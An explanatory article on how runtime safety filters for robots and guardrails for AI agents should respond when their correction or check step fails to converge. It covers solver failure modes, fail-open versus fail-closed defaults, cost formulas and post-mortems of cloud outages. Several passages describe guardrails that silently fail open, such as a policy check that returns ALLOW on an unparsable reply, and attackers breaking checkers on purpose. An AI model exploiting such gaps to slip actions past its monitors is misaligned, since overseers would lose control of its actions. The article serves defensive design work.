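# What runtime safety mechanisms should do when their correction step fails to converge

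## What is a correction step, and in what ways can it fail?

A runtime safety mechanism checks or changes a system's actions or outputs while the system is running. Control engineers call it a safety filter when it replaces an unsafe command to a machine with a safe one. For an AI model, it is usually called a guardrail, and it checks the model's inputs, outputs or tool calls (requests for a program to do something, such as delete a file). The mechanism acts before a proposed action takes effect, and it usually has little to do because the action is fine.

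When a proposed action is unacceptable, or might be, the mechanism's correction step tries to turn it into an acceptable one or to decide whether it is acceptable. This takes time and can fail. Meanwhile the robot keeps moving or the user keeps waiting, so the mechanism still has to do something. What it should do depends a good deal on why the correction step failed.

### Three mechanisms, one form

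For example, a hospital delivery cart might be 2 metres from a bed when its route planner commands a speed of 3 metres per second. The cart brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs v²/2 metres to stop from speed v, and anything above 2 metres per second is too fast. An optimizer finds the safe speed closest to the commanded one and sends 2 instead of 3. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), many safety filters work this way, solving at every control cycle for the command nearest to the proposed one that meets the safety condition. Others leave the command alone until the system reaches the edge of the safe region, then switch to a backup controller.

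A bank's fraud check is a classifier that approves or declines a card payment but never suggests a smaller one. Many guardrails work the same way, using a second AI model to classify a tool call as "allow" or "deny".

In a repair loop, a program checks a language model's output and, if it finds an error, sends the output back with a description of the error. For example, it might return a calendar entry because the date is missing. The program then checks the new version, and repeats the process until a version passes or it stops retrying.

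One notation covers all of these. Let u₀ be the proposed action. Let g(u) measure how badly an action u breaks the rule, with g(u) ≤ 0 meaning that u is acceptable. Let T be the deadline. By T, the correction step produces an accepted action u with g(u) ≤ 0, or a rejection of u₀, or nothing. For the optimizer, the task is:

minimize ‖u − u₀‖² subject to g(u) ≤ 0

In the corridor, g(u) = u² − 4 for speeds u ≥ 0, and the answer is u = 2. The classifier tests only u₀. The repair loop generates u₁, u₂, … and tests each until one passes or the count reaches a limit K.

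In the formal literature, a safety filter for machines consists of a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that overrides the proposal when the monitor rejects it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the same three parts to guardrails for generative AI. Mathematically, the intervention scheme is a function that returns an action for every situation and every proposal, but a computer evaluating that function may not return one by T.

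T can be very short. *Real-Time QP Solvers* (Dinh, 2025) reports that controllers coordinating the joints of a legged robot solve a new problem 100 to 1,000 times a second, which leaves 1 to 10 milliseconds for each. (A QP, or quadratic program, has a quadratic cost and linear constraints, and much of robot control takes this form.) Many such controllers solve one approximate problem per cycle and apply the result without finishing the search. Stopping early is therefore routine, and it is a problem only when the search has not found an acceptable action. For example, a robot filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) takes a fixed number of search steps towards the nearest action that a learned critic certifies as safe. If it finds none, a learned fallback policy takes over.

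### Five ways to come up empty

**No solution exists.** Suppose a nurse steps out half a metre in front of the cart while it is rolling at 2 metres per second. The highest safe speed is now 1. The brakes can shed only 0.1 metres per second in each tenth of a second, so the slowest speed on offer for the next cycle is 1.9. The problem is infeasible: no allowed action satisfies the constraint, however long the search. This failure carries the most information about danger, because if the model of the cart is right, the cart will break the constraint whatever it does, and the only open matter is by how much. (Designers often add a slack variable, which lets the optimizer break the constraint at a stated price, so that it always has something to return.)

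A solver can report that a problem is infeasible when a solution exists. Dinh tested eleven solvers on a walking problem made deliberately impossible by requiring one foot to carry more force than its upper limit, and all eleven correctly returned no solution. But on a different problem that did have a solution, ProxQP, a well-regarded solver, returned "infeasible" after one iteration at its default settings. Dinh proved that a solution existed by putting a quarter of the robot's weight on each foot, which satisfies every constraint with room to spare. Lowering one threshold let ProxQP find a solution. Dinh calls this "the dangerous kind of failure" because a supervising program will act on the wrong answer at once and trigger an unnecessary fallback.

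**A solution exists, but the search did not find it by T.** This failure may be due to the software alone. In the same tests, the solver qpOASES took 4.56 seconds on one problem with its default options and 20 milliseconds with a preset that its library supplies for this kind of control. The control period was 30 milliseconds, so a robot using the default options would have missed its deadline by a factor of about 150, even though its situation was no more dangerous than with the preset.

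From inside the program, a timeout looks the same whether or not a solution exists. *A Dual Active-Set Solver for Embedded Quadratic Programming Using Recursive LDL' Updates* (2021) points out that a solver with no test for infeasibility might never finish on an impossible problem, so some timeouts occur because there is no solution. Searches that use random sampling have a related limit. The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) draws N candidate command sequences at each step and is designed to override the proposed command only when the chance of drawing a safe sequence is below some small ε. Safe sequences may still exist when it does. If one draw in a hundred would be safe, a hundred independent draws miss every safe one about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

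**The solver stopped on a numerical error.** Computers round their numbers, and in a badly scaled problem the rounding errors can make the answer unreliable. The *Cardinal Optimizer (COPT) User Guide* (2022), the manual for a commercial solver, lists a status code for "numerical difficulties" separate from those for an infeasible model, a time limit, an iteration limit and an imprecise solution. This error is weak evidence about whether the action is safe or dangerous, because it points to a problem with the arithmetic or with an input, such as a broken sensor reading.

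A solver can also return an answer that is only approximately correct. OSQP's *Status values and errors* lists eleven exit statuses for this free solver. One is "solved inaccurate", which means the answer meets the conditions only at tolerances ten times looser than those the user set. Such an answer may be usable, or it may leave g(u) slightly above zero. A program that reduces the eleven statuses to "solved" and "not solved" can no longer identify these answers.

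**The check gave no verdict.** A classifier can time out, its server can be down, or its reply can be unreadable. The action may be harmless or terrible, and the probability of either is roughly what it was before the check ran. (Roughly, because strange inputs are probably more likely than ordinary ones to break a checker, and an attacker may break it deliberately.)

**The repair loop reached its retry limit.** This differs from having no verdict, because the checker found a fault in each of K attempts. Those rejections don't prove that every possible version would fail, and they are weaker evidence than rejections of K independent attempts, because the same model may repeat its mistake. "Retry" can also mean repeating a failed connection. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 40 popular open-source agent systems and found code for error handling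 and retries in 38 of them. One typical example waits longer and longer between attempts, which is a remedy for a failed connection. A counter that reads "5 of 5 attempts failed" could therefore mean five rejected drafts, which provide a good deal of evidence, or five failed connections, which provide no verdict.

### Why "unsafe" and "not checked" must stay apart

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, has an optional policy check that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model should answer allow, deny or ask the user. Weng and colleagues traced what the code does with the reply. Five of the six return paths let the call through, including those for an empty reply, a reply that does not parse, and a failed request. Two later guards are sound and would block the call if a checker broke down, but they never fire because the policy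 check returns the same ALLOW for a breakdown as for an approval.

STORM, a system that writes research articles, makes the same error on a smaller scale. It asks a model whether a user's topic is suitable, and the prompt allows only "Yes." or "No." as an answer. Weng and colleagues found that the code checks only whether the reply starts with "No". The code therefore approves the topic if the model replies with a lowercase "no" or refuses to answer.

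Treating every missing verdict as "unsafe" does less immediate harm than treating it as "safe", but it makes the record inaccurate and the next step harder to choose. The system should replace an unsafe action with a different one, whereas an unchecked action needs another try at the check or a different checker. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guardrail for tool-using agents with formally verified rules, counts calls that break a rule separately from calls it blocked because it could not determine their effect, such as general shell commands or market orders without a price. In its medical tests, the policy refused to register the patient in every harmless case, and most of the later calls then failed because the patient did not exist. Counting those failures as dangerous attempts would be badly misleading.

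Older fields have settled this in their data formats. In a draft access-control standard from OASIS, an industry standards body, a decision is Permit, Deny, Indeterminate or NotApplicable. NotApplicable is for requests that no policy covers. Gemini CLI handles that case by judging the call against an empty policy. Test harnesses need to make the same kind of distinction. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an audit of damage done by AI agents, records a verifier failure, "never a silent pass", when a verifier exceeds its 30-second limit.

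### Open, closed, silent, operational

When the power goes out, an electronic door lock that fails open releases the door and lets anyone in, while one that fails closed holds the door shut. Similarly, a runtime safety mechanism fails open if the proposed action goes ahead unchecked or uncorrected when the mechanism fails, and fails closed if the failure blocks the action.

For electronic locks, failing open is called "fail safe" and failing closed is called "fail secure". *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, defines a fail-safe lock as unlocked without power and a fail-secure lock as locked. It recommends fail-secure locks for most doors, except where people need to get in quickly in an emergency. Both terms describe the outside of the door, and people inside can usually still walk out, so the same door can fail closed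 to an intruder and open to someone fleeing a fire. Similarly, a safety mechanism that handles several kinds of action may need to fail open for some and closed for others, depending on whether wrongly blocking the action would do more harm than wrongly allowing it.

"Open" and "closed" have opposite effects in valves and electrical circuits. A valve that fails closed blocks the fluid, but a switch that fails closed keeps conducting current. Software uses the terms as they apply to doors and valves, so a software mechanism that fails closed blocks.

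A fail-silent system stops producing any output when it fails. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found one author who described fail-silent parts both as carrying on in a reduced mode and as ceasing to operate. They left the term out of their own taxonomy, partly because sudden silence from a part that should always be active is itself a signal. When a correction step goes silent, the effect depends on the receiver. A motor that receives no new command may repeat its last one, which lets the old action continue, or it may stop, which blocks the action.

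A fail-operational system continues to provide its service after a fault. The standard example is an aircraft landing in fog, where an automatic rollout system steers the aircraft along the runway after touchdown. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems* (2026), which gives the American regulator's criteria for low-visibility landing, says a fail-operational rollout system must keep the aircraft within 70 feet of the centreline after any single malfunction. The FAA also recognises fail-passive rollout systems, whose loss must make the automatic flight control disconnect, leaving the pilot to steer. Uruguay's aviation authority, DINACIA, describes a hybrid that is fail-operational as a whole, although its automatic landing system is only fail-passive. If the automatic system fails, a monitored head-up display lets the pilot complete the landing by hand.

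The label depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car with electronic steering, in which two motors drive one steering rack. Motor A develops a fault and stops producing torque. If motor B can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B can supply only part of it, but enough to drive safely, they call the steering fail-degraded. Other authors use "fail-operational" for reduced service as well.

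### The possible responses

Products that police AI agents tend to offer a short menu. In the published descriptions that *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) surveys, an action either proceeds or raises an alert and waits for a human. Robotics assumes a longer one: a safety filter also needs "a fallback when optimization fails", in the words of *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field. Across both fields, a mechanism whose correction step has come up empty has these options:

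- It can let u₀ through as proposed.
- It can block u₀ and send nothing in its place.
- It can send the least bad correction found, the one with the smallest residual violation (the amount by which the action finally sent still breaks the constraint).
- It can switch to a fallback action that someone prepared in advance, such as braking to a stop.
- It can abstain, which means declining to act or answer and telling the user so.
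- It can escalate, passing the case to a person or to a slower and stronger check.

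## When is it safer to block, and when to let the action through?

Blocking an action and letting it through are the simplest responses to a failed check. A program that hits an unexpected error will do one or the other, even if nobody decided which. Security engineers have mostly favoured blocking since the 1970s. Some engineers who run large internet services have recently moved towards letting actions through, after outages in which a broken check stopped harmless traffic around the world. The two groups are concerned about different harms, and a short calculation helps show which matters more in a given case.

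### The case for blocking

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made the classic argument for blocking by default in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a paper about keeping the users of a shared computer out of one another's files. One of their eight design principles, "fail-safe defaults", is that nobody gets access unless a rule grants it.

They gave two main reasons. First, the designers of a large system will overlook some files, and a default of no access protects those files. Second, mistakes are easier to notice when rules grant access, because a faulty rule usually refuses someone who should get in, and that person complains. When rules exclude people instead, a mistake usually admits someone who should stay out, and this can go on for years because everything appears to work. Gemini CLI's policy check has this less noticeable kind of fault. It returns ALLOW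 when it breaks down, so the user sees only a tool call that succeeded.

Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about missing permissions, not timeouts, but their reasoning applies well enough, because a check that returned nothing has not granted permission. Blocking also tends to be easier to reverse, since a customer can resend a blocked payment an hour later but may never recover money that went to a fraudster.

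The argument for blocking assumes that refusal does little damage. Saltzer and Schroeder called a wrong refusal "a safe situation", and for files on a shared computer it usually was, because it only delayed someone.

### The case for letting through

Blocking a service is unsafe when that service protects people. For example, a hospital might keep adrenaline in an electronic cabinet that checks each nurse's badge against a server. If the server is down during a cardiac arrest, the patient may die because the cabinet stays locked, even though the nurse is almost certainly not trying to steal the drug.

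Another reason to let the action through is that checks break, and a service that needs every check to pass stops whenever one is down. Suppose a service has ten checks that fail independently and are each available 99.9 percent of the time. All ten are working 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99.0 percent of the time, so if each one blocks when it is down, the checks alone stop the service for about 87 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours for a single check. Nearly all the requests that arrive during those hours are harmless.

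### Comparing the costs

Let p be the probability that the action would do harm, given that the check failed. Let H be the cost of that harm, and let B be the cost of blocking, which includes lost work, delay and any harm that the service would have prevented. Letting the action through has an expected cost of p × H, and blocking it costs B. The mechanism should therefore block if

p × H > B

or, equivalently, if p is greater than B/H. (Strictly, blocking an action that would have done harm wastes nothing, so the right-hand side should be (1 − p) × B. For small p the difference is negligible.)

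Suppose a blocked request wastes $2 of a user's time (B) and a harmful one does $10,000 of damage (H). The threshold for p is then B/H, or 0.0002. If p = 0.0001, an unchecked request does $1 of damage on average, less than the $2 cost of blocking, so the mechanism should let it through. If p = 0.002, the average damage is $20, so the mechanism should block it. Designers who know B and H exactly can still choose wrongly if their estimate of p is inaccurate.

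It is tempting to use the ordinary rate of harmful actions for p, since operators often have a figure for it. This is frequently too low, because hard cases are likelier to break the check. A very long or strangely formatted request takes more time to classify, and such requests may include more than their share of harmful ones. If r is the ordinary rate of harm, and the check fails k times as often on harmful actions as on harmless ones, Bayes' rule gives

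p = kr / (kr + 1 − r)

When r = 0.0001, p is almost exactly at the threshold of 0.0002 if k is 2, and rises to 0.002 if k is 20. The two cases in the example could therefore be the same service with the same users, but with different guesses about k. An attacker may also cause failures deliberately, either to get an action through unchecked or, according to tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, to make a service refuse its own users.

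When a check is down for everyone, k is 1 and p falls back to r. An incident at Google shows how the two situations can mix. On 27 February 2026, engineers changed the configuration of a safety filtering service that supports all of the company's Gemini models. Google Cloud (2026) reported that "some specific requests" then triggered faulty code paths and the service lost capacity, so customers received errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes. The requests that triggered the fault were unusual, and a cautious operator might have wanted to block them. Most of the others presumably failed only because they arrived during the outage. A mechanism that can tell an isolated failure from a general outage can use a higher p for the isolated failure, so it may be right to block then but not during an outage.

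A correct finding of infeasibility or a run of rejected drafts raises p far more than a server outage does.

### When blocking does harm, or the harm is permanent

The rule treats blocking as one act with a known cost, and some systems have no such act. If a filter blocks the next command to a hospital cart rolling at 2 metres per second, the cart does not cease to exist for a tenth of a second. It coasts, brakes or repeats its last command, and each of these has its own chance of hitting someone. The designer then has to compare the expected cost of everything the machine could do, including carrying on as proposed, and choose the smallest. (This is why controllers usually have a prepared fallback.)

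An AI agent can be in the same position. When moving a customer database, it might delete the old copy and then ask to write the new one. If the check on the write times out, blocking it leaves the customer with no database. It would be better to check the whole job before the first step, when blocking is still harmless.

Irreversible harm poses a different problem for the rule, because H can be so large that nobody can measure p precisely enough to apply it. As a statistical rule of thumb, if n independent trials produce no harm, the probability of harm is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Showing that p is under 0.0002 therefore takes about 15,000 unchecked actions in a row without harm, and if H were a million times B, it would take about 3 million. Few operators will have such a record for a check that rarely fails, and collecting one would mean letting through the actions in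 question. For an action like deleting the only backup, it makes sense to block without waiting for a good estimate of p, unless blocking would also do permanent harm, as it might at the adrenaline cabinet.

### When one check fails for everyone

A person whose single request fails can often use another service or ask for help, but in a large outage the alternatives may be down too, along with the tools needed for the repair. B then rises faster than the number of blocked requests. If costs only added up, the number of failures would not affect the choice. With p = 0.0001, blocking a million requests in the example would cost $2 million and letting them through would cost $1 million, the same ratio as for one request. Three outages in 2025 give some idea of how B comes to rise faster.

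Google Cloud checks API requests against authorisation, quota and other policies, using a system built around a program called Service Control. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers added a new quota check to Service Control on 29 May. The new code could not handle blank fields, but it did not run during the rollout because no policy used it yet. At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database and reached every region within seconds. Service Control crashed when it read the policy, then restarted, read it again and crashed again.

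Requests to Google Cloud, Google Workspace and Google Security Operations failed with 503 ("service unavailable") errors. Ventrata, an affected customer, warned that some of its checkout orders and payments might not go through. Google switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes, but in its larger regions the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database by all accessing it at once. One region took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, and ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the knock-on effects ended after 6 pm. The outage also took down Google's system for announcing outages, so its first public notice came about an hour late.

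Google promised to split Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one check breaks. This is easy to justify for quotas, since letting some customers exceed their limits for a few hours would do far less harm than the outage did. Google did not say whether authorisation checks would also fail open. If they did, a broken check could give strangers access to customers' data, and the harm H would be far greater.

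The second outage was at Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors and filters the traffic. One of its filters, Bot Management, scores each request by how likely it is to have come from an automated program. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows, which more than doubled the length of the file listing the traits that the scoring model uses. The proxy software that carries the traffic had a limit of 200 traits, well above the roughly 60 normally used. It could not handle a file above the limit, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages.

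In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) dated the start of the failures to 11:20 UTC. Core traffic was largely flowing again by 14:30, and everything was back to normal at 17:06. (The company's later repair plan, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), gives about two hours and ten minutes for the outage, which does not fit those times.)

Several of Cloudflare's products lost a check at the same time and responded differently, which makes the outage unusually informative:

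- The newer version of the proxy returned errors for all traffic that depended on Bot Management.
- The older version gave every request a score of zero and carried on. Sites that ignored the score noticed nothing, but sites with rules to block bots turned away large numbers of real visitors.
- The email filter lost a source of data on senders' reputations. It kept delivering mail with less accurate spam detection, and Cloudflare observed no critical effect on customers.
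- Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications, refused most new logins while existing sessions continued. Nobody whose login failed reached an application.

The email filter was probably right to fail open, and Access was probably right to fail closed. An extra spam message wastes a few seconds of its reader's time, whereas an unidentified visitor to a payroll system could do serious damage. The older proxy was faulty because it used zero to mean "no score", but customers' rules treated zero as a verdict, so the proxy seemed to fail open while in effect blocking people.

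Cloudflare promised to review how each module of its proxy fails, to add more switches for turning features off globally, and to check its own configuration files as strictly as users' files. It had not finished this work when the third outage began on 5 December.

A critical vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites, was disclosed that week. Cloudflare's web application firewall, which looks for malicious requests, read only the first 128 kilobytes of a request's body, and the company was raising this limit to 1 megabyte to protect React users. An internal testing tool did not support the larger size, so engineers turned it off. This triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years in the older proxy. The code skipped a rule as instructed, then tried to read the rule's result, which did not exist. Almost every request to an affected site returned an error. Cloudflare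 (2025) reported that the outage lasted about 25 minutes and that the affected customers accounted for about 28 percent of its web traffic.

This time the company promised "Fail-Open" error handling. If a configuration file was corrupt, its systems would log the error and then either return to a known good state or let traffic through without scoring it. Some services would probably let the customer choose whether to fail open or closed.

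That choice matters because the December case is harder than the November one. A firewall that failed open would have passed unfiltered traffic in a week when attackers had just learned of a serious new weakness, so p was probably well above its usual level. The error pages only did harm to sites that did not use React, but for a site running a vulnerable version, 25 minutes of error pages may have been less harmful than a break-in. Site owners can tell which group they are in, which Cloudflare cannot easily do.

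Blocking also delayed the repairs. The *Code Orange* plan explains that in both outages, Cloudflare's own security controls kept staff from the tools they needed. In November, many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare check for human visitors, which was also down. B should include losses like these, which a designer who considers one request at a time will miss.

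By the time Cloudflare announced in 2026 that the work was complete, its policy was more selective than "fail open". A system that receives an unreadable configuration now keeps the last one that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". The system fails open or closed only if no old version is available, and engineers have decided which for each case by asking whether reduced service is better than none. Bot Management, for example, scores traffic with the old file and, if it can't, passes the traffic unscored. Using an old file, when one exists, is a good way to avoid choosing between blocking everything and letting everything through. The filter still works, mistaken blocks are no more common than usual, and p rises only to the extent that the file is out of date.

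These post-mortems are evidence about B. They show that blocking can do enormous harm, which the companies measured in minutes and failed requests. None of the companies estimated how many attacks would have succeeded if the same checks had failed open, so we can't get the other side of the inequality from the post-mortems.

### When users switch the check off

Users may turn off a check that blocks too often. Let d be the probability that one wrongful block leads a user to turn the check off, and V the value of the protection lost. The total expected loss from a wrongful block is then B + dV.

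In the running example, suppose the check would have screened another 10,000 requests for this user. At the ordinary rate of 0.0001, one of them would be harmful, so V is $10,000. If one wrongful block in 1,000 leads someone to turn the check off, the cost of a block rises from $2 to $12. With p = 0.002, letting the action through costs $20 on average, so the mechanism should still block. If the figure is one in 500, a block costs $22, and the mechanism should let the action through. Making the check fail less often would usually be better than letting risky actions through, but the calculation shows how a strict policy can reduce safety over time by leading people to turn the check off.

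Cloudflare scaled back a wider firewall inspection before its users had to. According to *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025), the company reversed the increase to 1 megabyte for its paid plans after false positives rose. Free plans kept the new limit because they had seen no such rise, and paying customers could still request it.

When users cannot turn off a check, they may work around it. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, suggested that affected companies ask whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved online services. Because these were questions, they don't show how common such workarounds were. But a workaround set up "just for now" can outlast the outage and permanently bypass the check, and this harm would not appear in Cloudflare's figures.

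### Policies that vary with the risk

H and B differ so much between actions that a single system-wide default will be wrong for some of them. Designers can instead sort actions by risk in advance and choose a default for each group.

*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes a design for AI agents and other autonomous systems in which the response to a timeout depends on the action's risk. One component proposes an action, a "safety oracle" scores it, and an enforcement layer uses the score to decide how to handle the action. The oracle also outputs an uncertainty estimate, and a separate measure records how thoroughly people or other programs have audited similar cases. If the oracle exceeds its time limit on a high-risk action, the enforcement layer blocks the action and opens a priority audit case. High-risk actions include irreversible operations, the use of privileged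 tools and physical actions with a large impact. A lower-risk action may go ahead after a timeout, but the system must log and escalate it. If the oracle keeps failing, a "circuit breaker" moves the whole deployment into a degraded mode, so that one slow component does not bring down everything that depends on it.

The groups are a rough substitute for H. An operator can write them down without knowing p, which is the hardest number to estimate. But they lose information, because two actions in the same group get the same treatment even if one check failed in a general outage and the other failed on a single bizarre request.

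Malomgré and Simoens tested their design on a simulated assistant that drafts replies to patients. At first, the enforcement layer allowed 6 of 15 cases and escalated the other 9. After two rounds of updates to the oracle and the audit record, it allowed 9, blocked 6 and escalated none. A cautious system can therefore escalate fewer cases as it gains experience, although 15 cases with a simplified oracle are only a demonstration. The test covered uncertain verdicts but not timeouts, so the timeout policy is still an untested proposal.

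A fixed default of blocking is more dangerous for a robot, which may be gripping an object or a person when the check fails. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) addresses this for robots whose plans come from a language model. The operator signs a description of the mission, and a gate compares every action with it. For ordinary actions the gate fails closed, rejecting the action if the mission has expired, a field is missing, information about the robot's state is out of date, or the gate's own software has an error. If the gate crashes, the model's proposed action must not go straight to the motors either.

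A small set of emergency actions can remain available at all times. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. A separate policy authorises these actions in advance and sets narrow conditions for each. They must not depend on the gate, its clock or the network, because the robot has to be able to carry them out when any of those is down.

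The conditions are necessary because an emergency action can be harmful at the wrong moment. A robot arm that releases its grip may drop what it is holding, and a robot that stops in a doorway may block an escape route. Conditions are also easy to forget. In an early test of AuthGuard-R, the gate accepted a command to return to base because the mission policy didn't require the battery to be low. Once the developers added that requirement, the gate rejected the same command.

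A component separate from the supervised system should assign each action to its risk group. In AuthGuard-R, such a component translates each proposed action into a standard type before the gate assesses its risk, so the language model cannot get more lenient treatment by describing the action in milder words.

### What NIST and the EU AI Act require

Official rules mostly leave the choice between blocking an action and letting it through to the organisation that runs the system. SP 800-53 is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls for federal systems. Its control SC-24, "Fail in Known State", requires a system to enter a state that the organisation has defined for each listed type of failure, while preserving specified information about what it was doing. Control SI-17, "Fail-Safe Procedures", requires the organisation to list failure conditions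 and carry out a matching procedure when one occurs. NIST's examples include alerting an operator, restarting the system, shutting down processes and doing nothing.

An organisation could satisfy either control with a check that fails open, if it chose this beforehand. For the failures on the list, SC-24 excludes a result that nobody chose, such as one that depends on how a programmer happened to handle an exception.

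Article 15 of the EU AI Act will impose a broader requirement, that high-risk AI systems be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". The article does not define a fail-safe plan or specify whether a system should block or allow an action when a check fails. Recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes such plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it encounters certain anomalies or leaves its intended limits. This suits a chatbot that can stop answering, but it offers little guidance for a machine that has no safe way to stop.

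## How can an optimizer tell before its deadline that it will not find a correction?

A machine that cannot simply stop needs early warning that its filter cannot produce a correction. If the optimizer detects this 1 millisecond into a 20-millisecond control cycle, the controller has 19 milliseconds to do something else, rather than the none it would have if the optimizer kept searching until the deadline.

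Many safety filters solve problems simple enough that a program can check whether a solution exists before searching for one, or that engineers can prove in advance how much work the search will take.

### The control barrier function

A common kind of safety filter measures safety with a single number, h(x), where x is the state of the machine, such as its position and speed. A state is safe when h(x) ≥ 0. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, some command keeps h from falling too fast. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) lists cruise control, walking robots and quadrotors among the uses of control barrier functions.

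For the hospital cart, which brakes at 1 metre per second squared, a good choice is the distance d to the nearest obstacle minus the distance the cart needs to stop:

h = d − v²/2

A command cannot set h directly, but it affects how fast h rises or falls. If the machine moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, then h changes at the rate Lf h + Lg h·u. In each cycle the filter solves a quadratic program:

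minimize ‖u − u₀‖² subject to Lf h(x) + Lg h(x)·u ≥ −α h(x) and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

Here g(x) describes how commands move the machine, unlike g(u) in the first section, which measures rule-breaking. Lf h is the rate at which h would change under a command of zero, and Lg h is what each unit of command adds to that rate. The positive constant α sets how fast h may fall, so that h may fall quickly when it is large but not at all when it is zero. The last condition contains the actuator limits, the strongest commands the motors and brakes can carry out.

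Suppose u is the cart's acceleration, between −1 and 1 metre per second squared, and α is 1 per second. Lf h and Lg h then both equal −v, so at 2 metres per second the condition is −2 − 2u ≥ −h. If the obstacle is 4 metres away, h is 2 and the condition becomes u ≤ 0. A planned acceleration of 0.5 is reduced to 0, and the cart holds its speed. If the obstacle is 2 metres away, h is 0 and only full braking (u = −1) satisfies the condition.

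### Testing for a solution directly

When the nurse steps out half a metre ahead of the cart, h drops to 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and the condition becomes −2 − 2u ≥ 1.5. The left side is largest under full braking, when it equals 0. Since 0 is less than 1.5, no allowed command satisfies the condition, and the filter can detect this with one comparison.

The same test works for any number of actuators, as Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, show. They write the condition as a·u ≥ b, where a is Lg h and b is −Lf h − αh. Each actuator contributes its own term to a·u, so the largest total comes from setting every actuator to whichever of its limits helps more:

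M = Σ max(aᵢ u_min,i , aᵢ u_max,i)

A solution exists exactly when b ≤ M. The test can account for actuators that take time to move by narrowing each actuator's limits to what it can reach within one cycle.

When there are several constraints, each can pass this test separately even if no command satisfies them all. A person ahead of the cart might require u ≤ −0.5, while a second cart close behind requires u ≥ −0.2. The brakes can satisfy either constraint alone. But rewriting the first as −u ≥ 0.5 and adding the second gives 0 ≥ 0.3, which is false, so no command can satisfy both. Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that whenever such constraints conflict, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction of this kind. The weights are a certificate of infeasibility, which a second program can check with a few multiplications. *Integral Control Barrier Functions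 with Input Delay* (2026) uses a form of the lemma to test pairs of safety constraints.

For a drone among many obstacles, *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) suggests first running a small linear program to check whether any command satisfies all the constraints. This is simpler than the quadratic program because it does not have to find the command nearest to u₀, but it is still a search and needs its own deadline.

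All these tests cover a single instant. If a designer had set h to the distance d alone, a cart rolling at a steady 2 metres per second would satisfy the condition (now v ≤ d) until the obstacle was 2 metres away. Just after that, the condition would fail, but the cart needs 2 metres to stop and could no longer avoid a collision. With h = d − v²/2, full braking makes the left side zero at any speed, so a solution exists as long as h ≥ 0. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which a filter always has a solution. A designer who can prove those conditions before deployment has the earliest warning, although a nurse who steps out suddenly can still push h below zero.

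### What an interrupted search returns

Even when a solution exists, an ordinary solver stopped before finding it may return a command that breaks the constraint. The speed limit from the first section, u² ≤ 4 with a proposed speed of 3, is an example. Many solvers replace a curved constraint with a straight-line approximation, solve that easier problem, and repeat from the new point. At u = 3 the approximation is 9 + 6(u − 3) ≤ 4, so the first answer is about 2.17. The second is about 2.006. The answers approach 2 from above, so each one is slightly over the limit. A cart sent off at 2.17 metres per second needs 2.35 metres to stop, and it has only 2.

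A solver stopped early can return a command that violates its constraints, even when they are linear. *ElastiQP* (Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the active-set method, which searches for the constraints that will be exactly at their limits in the best answer. The primal version satisfies every constraint throughout the search but needs a starting point that already does so. The dual version doesn't need such a point and can start from the previous cycle's work, but it satisfies all the constraints only when it finishes. A filter that stops a dual solver early should therefore check the returned command against the constraints before sending it.

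Anytime-feasible methods avoid the problem by searching only among safe points. *Anytime-Feasible First-Order Optimization via Safe Sequential QCQP* (2025) defines the property as follows: if the starting point satisfies every constraint, so does every later point, and the objective decreases at each step. For the cart, such a search might start at 1 metre per second and move to 1.6 and then 1.9. Stopping it early leaves the cart slower than necessary but still safe.

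*Inherently robust suboptimal MPC for autonomous racing with anytime feasible SQP* (Numerow, Zanelli and colleagues, 2024) tests a method of this kind on miniature race cars, on a track 46 centimetres wide. The solver calculates the slopes of the constraints once, then repeatedly evaluates the true constraints and corrects the plan until it satisfies them. After this inner loop, the solver can stop or start another round to improve the plan. The controller ran 30 times a second and took, on average, 8 of the 33 milliseconds available per cycle. That was 54 to 58 percent longer than a single step of the standard method, whose plans could break the constraints.

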